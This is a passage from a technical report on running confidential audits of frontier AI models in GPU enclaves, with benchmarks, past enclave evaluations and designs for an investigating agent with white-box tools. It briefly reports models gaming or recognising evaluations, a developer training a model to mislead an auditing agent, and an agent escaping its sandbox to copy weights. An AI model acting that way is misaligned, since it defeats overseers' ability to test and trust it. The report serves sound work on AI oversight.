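| 8,000 | 12.6% lost | 8.3% lost |
| 16,000 | 11.4% lost | 2.2% lost |
| 32,000 | 14.5% lost | 1.9% lost |

In the MiniMax run, longer prompts meant larger all-reduces between GPUs. Qwen had no such exchange in its attention layers, so its fixed overhead became a smaller share of the total as the calculations grew. The two runs also used different models, number formats and numbers of GPUs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the all-reduces. Long prompts don't always reduce performance under tensor parallelism. On eight B200s, MiniMax showed no measurable loss with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

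An investigating agent that submits long documents and asks for short verdicts would have overhead nearer the high end of these results. Caching the earlier conversation reduces this overhead. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parties could also copy the attention layers and distribute the experts across GPUs, provided the extra copies fit in memory.

### If the audit trains the model

An overseer may want to fine-tune the model, for example to test whether a little training brings back a dangerous skill it appears to lack. Training exchanges much more data between GPUs than serving. On eight B200s, confidential mode lengthened each training step by 13% for a conventional 41-billion-parameter model and by 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion. With 8-bit arithmetic, confidential mode lengthened the conventional model's steps by 24%, because calculation was faster and communication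 took up a larger share of the time.

Memory is a more serious obstacle than speed. Full training commonly uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. The running example would need around 12 terabytes, more than the combined GPU memory of ten H200 servers. An audit on one server could instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This may be enough to recover a hidden skill, but a negative result would be less convincing than one from full training.

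### Renting part of a switch fabric

On a Hopper server, a tenant in confidential mode can use either one GPU or all eight. On a B300 server, the operator can divide the NVSwitch network into partitions and assign each to a different confidential VM. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches before the VM starts. Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions on their server: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. Switching a partition on or off took 10 to 20 seconds.

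Two confidential VMs ran at once, each with two GPUs, and each VM could see only its own pair. Data moved within a pair at 510 gigabytes per second, roughly 45 times as fast as over the encrypted route between one GPU and the CPU. Four GPUs also connected correctly, but a software problem prevented tests of computation on them. A bug in the host's Fabric Manager blocked the eight-GPU test, so the evidence for eight GPUs comes from Asad and Grunseid's results on B200s and from NVIDIA.

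In an audit, partitions could separate the model from the agent. Four B300s have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the entire H200 server in the running example, so the audited model could occupy half of a B300 server and the agent could run in its own VM on the other half. The developer would no longer have to let the agent's code run in the VM that holds the weights, although white-box tools would still need an agreed way to access the model. The fixed partition sizes waste some hardware, since a model that needs five GPUs must take eight.

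The operator keeps control of Fabric Manager in this arrangement. Yin and Wang note that a tenant can check its GPUs and the state of its links, but cannot obtain signed evidence of which Fabric Manager program ran or how it set the switches' routes. Encryption should make misdirected traffic unreadable, but the operator could still interrupt the connection. A developer or overseer who distrusts the operator should treat the missing evidence as a known gap in the attestation.

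Confidential mode also blocks multicast, which lets a switch copy one message to several GPUs. Some fast programs for combining results depend on multicast, so the patched serving software includes a slower replacement for them. Disabling NVLink to avoid these complications would be a mistake, because communication between the GPUs on Yin and Wang's server then slowed to about 10 megabytes per second.

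### More than one server

At one byte per parameter, the 3-trillion-parameter model needs three H200 servers, three B200 servers or two B300 servers. At two bytes, it needs six H200 servers, five B200 servers or three B300 servers. Each server runs its own confidential VM, so the VMs have to verify each other's attestations and agree on encryption keys before they exchange activations.

Because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and GPU memory, activations take a longer route:

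1. A copy engine encrypts the data, and software in the first VM decrypts it.
2. The first VM encrypts the data again for the network, and the second VM decrypts it.
3. The second VM encrypts the data for its own GPU, which decrypts it on arrival.

How the model is split matters far more across servers than inside one. Yin and Wang measured about 40 microseconds for a tiny encrypted copy from a B300 to the CPU. If a copy in the other direction takes the same time, each exchange between servers takes at least 80 microseconds plus the network delay. If tensor parallelism spans the servers, the illustrative model's 160 exchanges add about 13 milliseconds per token, or 13 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. A pipeline split between two servers sends data to the second server once per token and returns a small result, which adds well under a second to the same answer.

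It therefore makes sense to split each block of layers among the GPUs of one server and use pipeline parallelism between servers. The total delay should be tolerable, though nobody appears to have tested it in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, and Yin and Wang measured only a single machine.

Large services often run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the key-value cache from one to the other. The blocked direct route also makes this transfer harder. Sending the 66-gigabyte cache from the earlier example through a single channel at 10 gigabytes per second would take almost seven seconds. Auditors may have to run both stages on the same GPUs, even if the public service separates them.

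TDISP, the direct-access standard, could eventually remove most of this detour, provided that both the GPU and the network card support it.

### A rack as one enclave

NVIDIA's alternative is a larger NVLink network. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack, so a model too big for eight GPUs can be split across them without using the ordinary network. NVIDIA advertises "near-native performance" for the whole rack as one protected domain. The rack would hold the 3-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter with about 14.7 terabytes to spare. It would also have room for full training of the running example. NVIDIA connects separate racks with InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a job too large for one rack would again depend on encrypted network traffic.

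As of early December 2026, no one had published independent measurements of a Rubin rack in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's product page gives no test results for the rack. The B200 results are a poor substitute because an all-reduce among 72 GPUs creates more total traffic than one among eight, and Rubin uses a newer generation of NVLink.

It is also unclear what evidence an outside party would receive. The rack has 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, so it is closer to 18 servers with a shared NVLink network than to one large server. NVIDIA advertises attestation on its product page but does not explain there how a verifier would confirm that all the trays and switches belong to the same protected group. An overseer would need that explanation, and evidence of how the operator configured the switches, before accepting the rack as a single enclave.

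Cloud companies are starting to offer the hardware. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported in October that Google's A5X machines, built on Vera Rubin NVL72, would become generally available in Europe in November. General availability doesn't mean customers can rent a whole rack in confidential mode, and there is no clear public evidence that any cloud company offers that option.

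Some support for the previous generation of racks is further along. Sina reported that in October 2026 NVIDIA extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to new eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs, the kind made by Intel and AMD. Google planned to support it on its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 NVL72 racks. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI already runs some of its largest workloads on Grace Blackwell racks, including for ChatGPT, so an audit on the same type of machine would reduce the risk that the model behaves differently from the public version. But NVIDIA's documented limit for its B200 and B300 servers is eight GPUs per protected group, and the October announcement did not establish that a whole Blackwell rack can form one group.

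In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described Google's TPU 8tx as the company's first confidential TPU, paired with AMD CPUs. Developers that serve their models on TPUs may eventually be able to host an audit without converting the model for NVIDIA hardware, though the 8tx would need the same outside testing first.

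## Audits and evaluations already run in enclaves

Evaluators have so far used much smaller machines than a Rubin rack or even the eight GPUs in the running example. Four projects between 2024 and 2026 developed ways to run a model and a set of tests in an enclave without either side showing its material to the other. The first two used public models and tests in place of real secrets. The 2026 evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used a private model and unreleased prompts, so it best indicates what two organizations will accept from each other.

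### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) and staff from Anthropic rehearsed such an evaluation with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for joint work on private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and one H100.

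Anthropic and AISI each ran a server that held its "secret" item and a mock version with the same format but invented contents, so a researcher at either organization could write and debug the evaluation without seeing the real item. The researcher then submitted the code, along with rules for its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organizations reviewed the code and signed their approval before the model and data went to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The researcher who had started the job received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

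The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the model and data, running the job and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on a tiny job. At the same pace, reviewers would need about 45 hours to approve 100 new tests one at a time for an investigating agent. The process would probably take longer with real secrets, because the 28 minutes exclude the internal approvals that each organization needs before such a call.

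The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would expose a trade secret in a private model. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the lock icon that marks a secure website. OpenMined later conceded in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had missed its central goal, since neither organization had put anything confidential in the enclave.

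### A chain from the audit to the user

A year later, researchers at the University of Cambridge added something the pilot lacked. In *Attestable Audits*, they designed a way for an ordinary user to check that the model answering a question is one that passed an audit. Their protocol has three stages, and in each stage an enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of its inputs to the hash of its output:

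1. Preparation: M → M_q
2. Audit: (M_q, audit code, test data) → R
3. Use: (M, prompt) → (answer, R)

M is the developer's full model, M_q is a version rounded to fewer bits, and R is the audit result. In the second stage, the developer and the auditor each encrypt their material for the enclave, and the audit code runs in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can't interfere with the measuring software. A public log stores the signed statements. In the third stage, the enclave that serves the public compares its model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. This ties the audit to the model the public uses, provided the public service also runs in enclaves.

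The first statement proves only that M_q came from M. The protocol lets a developer audit M_q and then serve M. This assumes that the two behave alike, which is uncertain because of rounding.

The prototype had no GPU. It ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own kind of enclave, which isolate only CPU cores and memory. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters rounded to four bits each. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarization and toxic conversation. They repeated the tests without an enclave on similar CPUs and on an L40S GPU:

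| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The prices in *Attestable Audits* show that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that is the ratio of the cost on an ordinary CPU ($2.61) to the cost on the GPU ($0.12).

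Most of this overhead came from the lack of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than an unprotected machine, though it cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine. An investigating agent would wait about nine minutes for a 1,000-token answer from this enclave, compared with five seconds from the GPU. The researchers expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Later measurements on such GPUs were much better, with a loss of about half the speed in the worst case.

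The enclave barely changed the benchmark results. The unprotected CPUs scored within three percentage points of it on MMLU, and the researchers attribute the difference to random sampling when the model generates text. The GPU scored higher because it used unrounded weights and different settings.

Because the model and benchmarks were public, nobody tested the design's secrecy with anything valuable. Both sides would also have to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology and runs the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers of the results can choose which maker to trust. This makes results harder to fake, but it puts the weights and tests at greater risk, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

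### Gemini and the unreleased prompts

Google DeepMind announced the Gemini evaluation in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied the weights and the software that runs them. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI verification, ran the first evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, the organization behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

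IT Brief New Zealand reported that MLCommons had already moved MedPerf, its platform for testing medical AI, to Google's confidential computing service. To evaluate Gemini, MLCommons used a reserve of prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. According to Trask and colleagues, data providers wrote them under strict secrecy agreements, and even the working groups that defined the hazards did not have broad access to them. Sending these prompts through Google's ordinary interface would have ended that secrecy.

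The enclave was a Google Cloud VM with Intel TDX and one H100. If the GPU held all of Gemini's weights, they took up at most 80 gigabytes, about a ninth of what the running example needs. Flash Lite is one of Google's small, inexpensive models, and it was no longer new. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview version to June 2025, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) presented results for a successor in March 2026. Google calls the model "frontier class", which overstates its capability. But its weights were secret, so the evaluation could still test whether Google and the evaluators could agree on terms.

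### The protocol in seven steps

An enclave on its own protects one customer from the cloud company, whereas an evaluation has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the difference with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They could start an enclave with a short public program that compares two numbers, announces which is larger and deletes everything. Both read the program, check the attestation and upload their numbers. The method works because both can read all the code. In an AI evaluation, some of the code is itself secret, so the protocol includes extra steps for reviewing it:

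1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can also switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party uses PySyft, OpenMined's software, to request an attestation and check it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or benchmark for the other to practice on. A standard interface for sending prompts makes this unnecessary.
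5. Each party uploads its private material and its code, with secret passages redacted if necessary.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with evidence from a tool called syft-restrict that the hidden passages call only permitted functions. Each then approves or rejects the code.
7. PySyft runs the code once both have approved it. The result goes to one party or both, depending on what they chose when they submitted the code.

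In this order, the weights and prompts enter the enclave at step 5, before anyone has approved the code at step 6. In the 2024 pilot, approval came first. The newer order is safe only if PySyft reliably blocks unapproved code, so each party would be prudent to upload encrypted material and withhold the key until step 7.

### How the allow-list works

A developer's hidden code can call only functions on an allow-list. These functions can calculate but cannot send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can accept the hidden code without reading it. The method assumes that any program can be broken down into functions too simple to contain a trade secret, and that a developer needs to hide only how it combines them.

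The same argument is weaker for the evaluator's hidden code, because that code must produce a result that leaves the enclave. If the code could read the weights, it could encode a few of them in a score using ordinary arithmetic. Trask and colleagues therefore require that functions on the evaluator's list also leak none of the developer's intellectual property. This requirement is much harder to define than "no network connection", because whether a function leaks anything depends on the data it receives.

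This problem was probably small in the Gemini evaluation, because Google's model server ran as a separate program inside the enclave. Evaluation code could send it prompts and read its answers through a local channel without accessing the weights. White-box tools need access to the model's internals, so an allow-list for them would have to specify how much of what they read may appear in the result.

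### What came out

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. The complete answers therefore left the enclave, whereas the general design sends the evaluator only summary figures. This seems reasonable for a first trial, because AVERI could examine odd answers by hand and OpenMined states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. A developer might be more worried in a longer audit, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model to imitate it.

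The paper on the evaluation doesn't include scores, the number of prompts or the running time. For the slowdown, it cites NVIDIA's 2023 figure of "less than 5%" and includes no new measurement. The paper is therefore evidence that the organizations could complete the procedure, but not of how safely Gemini behaved.

The missing scores matter especially because the exercise was meant to avoid contaminated tests. AILuminate has both practice and hidden prompts. If Gemini had been tested on both sets in the enclave, a large difference between the two scores would have suggested that earlier exposure to the practice prompts had inflated its practice score. Future trials could make this comparison with little extra work.

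### Three gaps that Google and its partners admit

The first gap is that the allow-list could not cover Google's proprietary functions. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing them with open-source components would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI accepted the setup knowing that some code would therefore run uninspected and unrestricted.

In principle, one of those functions could have copied AVERI's prompts to a place where Google could read them. Other limits on the enclave's outgoing traffic might have stopped it, but the allow-list would not have. There is no sign that this happened, but the evaluators had to trust Google about part of the code.

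The second gap is in the operating system. Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can build an identical file. In Trask and colleagues' general description of the method, every layer above the chip makers' firmware is built reproducibly, so the trial did not fully meet its own design.

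The third gap is in the attestation. The general method has each party verify the evidence itself, but in the trial Google's services signed and verified it, even though Google also owned the model and the cloud. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break them. That argument is much weaker when the cloud company itself has a reason to look at the protected data.

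All three gaps weaken the protection of the evaluators' prompts against Google, so the secrecy of those prompts depended partly on Google's honesty. The gaps pose much less risk to Gemini's weights, which stayed in Google's own cloud throughout, leaving AVERI and the Singapore institute little chance of obtaining them.

The evaluators were still better off than with an ordinary interface, where prompts can leak into training data by accident. To get the prompts out of the enclave, Google would have had to deliberately hide something in its code or falsify an attestation. That is a considerable deterrent for a company that cares about its reputation, but an overseer checking a developer it suspects of cheating would need stronger assurance.

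Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. Running the next trial in another company's cloud would separate the developer from the operator, and each evaluator could run its own verifier. The proprietary functions are harder to fix. Google could either rewrite them from open-source components, which might slow the model down, or let a trusted reviewer read them. Trask and colleagues plan to revisit both the security improvements and the inference code.

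An outside check of the trial itself would help too. The paper's 30 authors all belong to organizations that took part, and half of them list Google as an affiliation. Andrew Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. To their credit, the authors disclosed the gaps, but nobody independent has confirmed that there are no others.

As in 2024, the human work took longer than the computation. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of the cost of computing. They next aim to run the method across many servers with H100s or B200s, and to hide the model's architecture while the code is being prepared. According to NIST's *Announcement*, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined for joint research on private evaluations.

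### Reusable steps for more than two parties

Part of the delay arises because existing projects write a custom protocol for each audit and must establish the chain of trust again for each new combination of parties, materials and trusted suppliers. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supplies attested steps that several parties can reuse and combine into longer workflows.

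Steps like these can be chained under the Cambridge protocol because each of its statements links hashed inputs to a hashed output, so one step's output can become the next step's input. In the running example, one enclave might round the weights, another might run the overseer's agent on them, and a third might remove sensitive details from the agent's report. A second overseer repeating the audit could reuse the evidence for the rounded weights and replace only the agent. The chain is only as reliable as the software in each step, since an error in one calculation can carry into later steps even when the statement about it is signed.

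*Cove* describes three uses, in order of increasing complexity: letting a user confirm that a model with certified abilities produced an answer, running a confidential benchmark, and two-sided verification of capabilities. Its open-source software runs on Intel TDX in Phala's cloud, where the researchers demonstrated a confidential benchmark from beginning to end. The demonstration supports the claim that the parts work together, but it does not test whether competing organizations would agree to use them.

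### Distance from an open-ended audit

| | Pilot of 2024 | *Attestable Audits* | Gemini evaluation | *Cove* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One H100 and an AMD CPU, Azure | CPU cores only, Amazon | One H100 and an Intel CPU, Google Cloud | Intel TDX, Phala Cloud |
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Demonstration workflow |
| Developer's secret | Simulated | None; public model | Weights and some code | Weights and code, by design |
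| Evaluator's secret | Simulated | None; public tests | Unreleased prompts | Tests and code, by design |
| What ran | Five rows of data | 1,500 prompts | Two sets of prompts; size unpublished | A confidential benchmark |
| What came out | A result for one researcher, and timings | Scores, speeds and costs | Full answers to the evaluator; no public scores | A working demonstration |
| Main weakness | Architecture visible | Very slow; trust in Amazon | Uninspected code; Google on every side | Depends on the software in each step |

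The 2024 pilot is the furthest from an open-ended audit of a leading model, because it tested how two organizations approve a job, and the job did almost nothing. The Cambridge prototype ran a small set of real benchmarks, but its hardware could not hold a leading model or respond to an agent at a useful speed. The prototype's method of linking the audited model to the public service is still worth copying, because the Gemini evaluation had no equivalent.

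The Gemini evaluation came closest to the running example in the secrets it protected. To become that kind of audit, it would need at least eight times as many GPUs, a current and much larger model, and an operator other than the developer. It would also need a different way of approving code, because the seven steps don't allow for tests that an agent writes during the audit. *Cove* could make the stages of such an audit easier to assemble, but the workflow it demonstrated was also a benchmark.

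None of the four used an AI agent to choose the next test or a tool to read the model's activations. Pour Demain's white-box tests on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 and the auditor-in-a-box prototype each went further in one of these two respects.

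## Running an investigating agent beside the model

An enclave hides the programs and data inside it from the machine's operator, but it doesn't hide them from other programs in the same enclave. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, explains that programs in an enclave work on unencrypted data, which the processor encrypts again before writing it to main memory. If the overseer's agent runs in the same confidential VM as the developer's model, that encryption doesn't protect either from the other. An agent that escaped from its program could copy the weights, and a malicious program from the developer could read the agent's instructions.

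The agent writes code during the session, so approving software in advance cannot remove this danger. The parties also need a barrier, which they can build from ordinary software inside a single VM or create by giving the agent its own VM.

### One confidential VM or two

In a single VM, the operating system keeps the agent and the model apart, as it separates two users' programs on an office server. Tinfoil (2026) runs its customers' software this way, in containers inside a confidential VM with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs. One such VM could hold both the model and the agent from the running example. But containers in one VM ordinarily share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel could give the agent access to the model's weights.

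When the agent and the model run in separate VMs, the CPU encrypts each VM's memory with a different key, so an agent that takes over its own VM still cannot read the other's memory. Each VM checks the other's attestation before they open an encrypted connection. The agent's plans, scoring rules and unfinished findings never enter the model's VM, but the agent's prompts do because the model has to read them. The overseer still needs to review the software in the model's VM for this reason, and confirm that it can send data only to the agent.

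The encrypted connection itself adds little overhead. *OpenPcc* added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time per request with Llama 3 8B. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% added delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with an input of about 8,000 tokens. Both systems connected an ordinary client to an enclave, so a second enclave would add some more overhead.

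Hardware limits where the agent can run more than encryption does. A confidential VM on an H200 server gets either one GPU or all eight, so an audited model that needs more than one takes the whole server, and a separate agent needs a GPU elsewhere. On a B300 server, the model and the agent could each run in a VM with half of the GPUs. Splitting a model across fewer GPUs also reduces the relative slowdown from confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that, with one request at a time, the open model Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal speed on four B300s and 46% on eight. Each percentage compares the same number of GPUs with and without confidential mode, so these results don't show that the model runs faster on four GPUs than on eight.

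The two layouts differ most when the agent reads activations. In the illustrative model from earlier, with 80 layers and 6,144 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, the activations for a 30,000-token conversation take up 369 megabytes for one layer and 29.5 gigabytes for all 80. The table assumes that data leaves the GPU at 10 gigabytes per second, the rate Yin and Wang measured for copies on an H200. It also assumes a 10-gigabit network between the VMs and a text encoding that enlarges the data by a third.

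| | One confidential VM | Two confidential VMs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier between agent and weights | Operating system and sandbox | Separate memory encryption and a narrow interface |
| GPU memory with H200s | Both models share 1,128 GB | The audited model has all 1,128 GB; the agent uses another server |
| Time to deliver one layer | 0.04 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Time to deliver all 80 layers | 3 seconds | 34 seconds |

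A faster network would narrow the gap, but sending less data is a better remedy. Auditors often feed activations into a probe, a small classifier that might estimate whether the model is lying. If the probe runs inside the model's VM, only its score has to cross the network. The agent gets its answer sooner, and the developer doesn't have to hand over raw activations. Two VMs, with probes in the model's VM, work better for parties who distrust each other. A single VM is easier to set up and may be enough for a trial with a public model.

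### What the agent's tools need

Black-box prompting needs only a connection to the model, while white-box tools need access to the program that runs it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists three problems that prompting alone can miss: suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed.

The GLM-5.1 test used vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute. It captures the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the developers' description of the tool, small pieces of code called hooks copy these numbers into the CPU's memory and compress them without loss. When a model is split across GPUs by tensor parallelism, every GPU ends up with the same residual stream, so the tool copies it from only one. This avoids sending eight identical copies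 over the encrypted link, but all the captured data has to go through one GPU's connection.

The agent can also steer the model by supplying a steering vector, a list of numbers that the tool adds to the activations to push the model toward some behavior. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models may recognize a test and behave differently. It gives the steering used in alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example. Small models may not behave this way. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues that found GLM-5 gaming evaluations and Kimi K2.5 recognizing them, but did not find the same in smaller models. A steering vector for one layer of the illustrative model is only 12 kilobytes, so the slower link hardly matters. The hooks that apply it are more of a problem because they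 interfere with CUDA graphs.

Gradients show how strongly each part of a prompt influenced an answer. Computing them takes a backward pass through the model, with about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. The extra arithmetic should help hide the fixed delays of confidential mode, though McCann-Sayles and Verma give no timings for gradients. Software is the larger obstacle, because vllm-lens works only with the residual stream and the common alternative, Hugging Face's Transformers library, runs about ten times slower than vLLM. Eight H200s could not hold two copies of a 750-gigabyte model, one for vLLM and one for Transformers, so the agent would have to request gradients in batches between ordinary sessions.

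Confidential mode slows fine-tuning moderately. When Verma and Drean trained Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on eight H200s, throughput fell by 18.0% for full fine-tuning and by 32.3% for LoRA, which does less calculation in each step but needs almost as much coordination between the CPU and GPUs. LoRA's memory savings would still make it the practical choice for the running example. vllm-lens also works with LoRA weights, according to its package page, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*. An agent could therefore train a small addition and study the altered model without loading a second full copy.

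The agent also needs a sandbox for its own analysis code. Confidential mode should hardly affect code that stays on the CPU, but the sandbox's location matters greatly because a vllm-lens hook is Python code inside the program that holds the weights. A hook written by the agent could therefore read any of them. The agent should instead choose from approved settings, such as layer numbers and steering vectors, and run its own code somewhere that receives only the results. *vLLM-Lens* notes that coding agents can add new hooks fairly easily, which is convenient in research, but the developer would want to forbid it once an audit has started.

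| Tool | What it needs | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A connection to the model | Small with CUDA graphs |
| Captured activations | Hooks and copies to the CPU | Large if hooks force eager mode; slower copies |
| Steering | Hooks on every GPU | Large if hooks force eager mode |
| Gradients | A backward pass and different software | Probably modest; unmeasured |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | Training software and spare GPU memory | 32% or 18% less throughput on eight H200s |
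| The agent's own code | A CPU sandbox with no access to weights | Small |

### The GLM-5.1 test

Pour Demain's test is the closest published trial to the running example in size and tools. Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research there, had already argued for such access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), on the grounds that evaluators must understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. Pour Demain's later whitepaper proposes a controlled set of white-box functions: capturing activations, steering, computing input gradients and recording which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects. It also proposes limiting and monitoring the data that leaves the enclave. Pour Demain then showed in a technical brief, using Tinfoil's platform, that vllm-lens works in an enclave with the proposed access controls.

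McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 33 to 38% with the hooks attached. Their control runs show why:

| How the model ran | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Time added | Time added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not reported |
| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

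The times in seconds appear to come from a different model, because they don't match the percentages given for GLM-5.1. The range of 33 to 38% seems to combine GLM-5.1's 33.4% with the other model's 38.3%. The run that separates the effect of eager mode from that of the hooks also comes from the other model, so applying its result to GLM-5.1 is a reasonable inference, not a measurement.

A hook cannot run while a CUDA graph is replayed, because the GPU replays the graph without running any Python code. vllm-lens therefore turns the graphs off. Confidential mode added 0.601 seconds with the hooks attached and 0.525 seconds, or 87% as much, in eager mode without them. The hooks account for at most a few percentage points.

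The comparison between rows matters more to an auditor. Inside the enclave, the same work took 0.494 seconds with CUDA graphs and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens, about 4.4 times as long. Even without confidential mode, eager mode made the model 3.6 times slower. An overseer who planned for a 33% delay would badly underestimate how long white-box work takes.

By contrast, *vLLM-Lens* reports that the tool is only about 20% slower than plain vLLM. That test generated 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU, outside an enclave. Large batches probably hid much of the delay from eager mode in that test, but an agent that sends one question at a time would not get this benefit.

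McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest, as future work, running only the layers with hooks in eager mode and keeping graphs for the rest. This looks feasible because vLLM already divides its graphs at the attention layers. If an agent watched one layer out of 80, the other 79 could run at nearly full speed.

The model can also write its answer with graphs on, after which the finished conversation is fed back in and the activations are captured in a single pass. A 500-token answer takes 500 slow steps if the hooks run during writing, but only one if they run afterward. The vllm-lens package page has an example that captures activations while generating one token. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM's own feature for extracting internal states saves them only for the prompt. That would be enough here, because the finished answer is part of the prompt in the second pass. Small numerical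 differences could arise between the two passes, and the method can't help with steering, which has to happen while the model writes.

The lower figure for ordinary use has received more publicity. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the announcement of a November event in Brussels, reports 5 to 7% extra inference time at this scale. That agrees with the result for GLM-5.1 with CUDA graphs, but the announcement contrasts enclaves with black-box testing, and the delay is larger with white-box tools. Tlaie now leads OpenMined's work on AI audits, and he and Pour Demain used the event to propose a European pilot. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the confidential hardware ready for production but says developers still have to build and test the white-box layer. An optimized version of vllm-lens would be a good first goal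 for such a pilot.

### A plan that both sides sign

In the GLM-5.1 test, people chose the measurements. The auditor-in-a-box prototype instead puts a language model in the enclave to act as a neutral auditor. The model has open weights, so both parties can inspect it beforehand and try it on their own examples. *Auditor in a box* describes how a session works:

1. One party drafts a plan that lists the inputs, the steps and the permitted outputs. A step can be a piece of Python code or a prompt to the language model.
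2. The other party reviews and edits the plan. Both sign every step and the order in which the steps run.
3. Each party checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts its private data for that enclave.
4. The enclave runs the signed plan and releases only the agreed output.

One example plan lets an AI company monitor private chats for a particular kind of misuse. The enclave first checks that the company's question falls within a published monitoring policy. Gemma 4 31B then applies the question to the chats. Ordinary code removes personal details and withholds results about groups that are too small. A final check compares the output with the policy. The prototype has run example plans from beginning to end in one of Tinfoil's confidential VMs, but it isn't ready for routine use.

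The design also lets a party that the auditor wrongly flags appeal by submitting further evidence or proposing another question. The enclave judges the appeal under signed prompts. A public ledger records every attempt, which would expose someone who kept resubmitting small changes until one succeeded. A similar process would let a developer contest an agent's finding without reading all of the overseer's tests.

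If the auditing agent has open weights, a dishonest developer could practice manipulating its own copy and train the audited model to produce text that misleads the agent. An overseer could prevent this by keeping the agent's weights secret. But then the developer could not inspect the agent, and the agent might hide the developer's secrets in its report. Strict limits on the report are the best protection against such a leak.

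### Why nobody can approve every step

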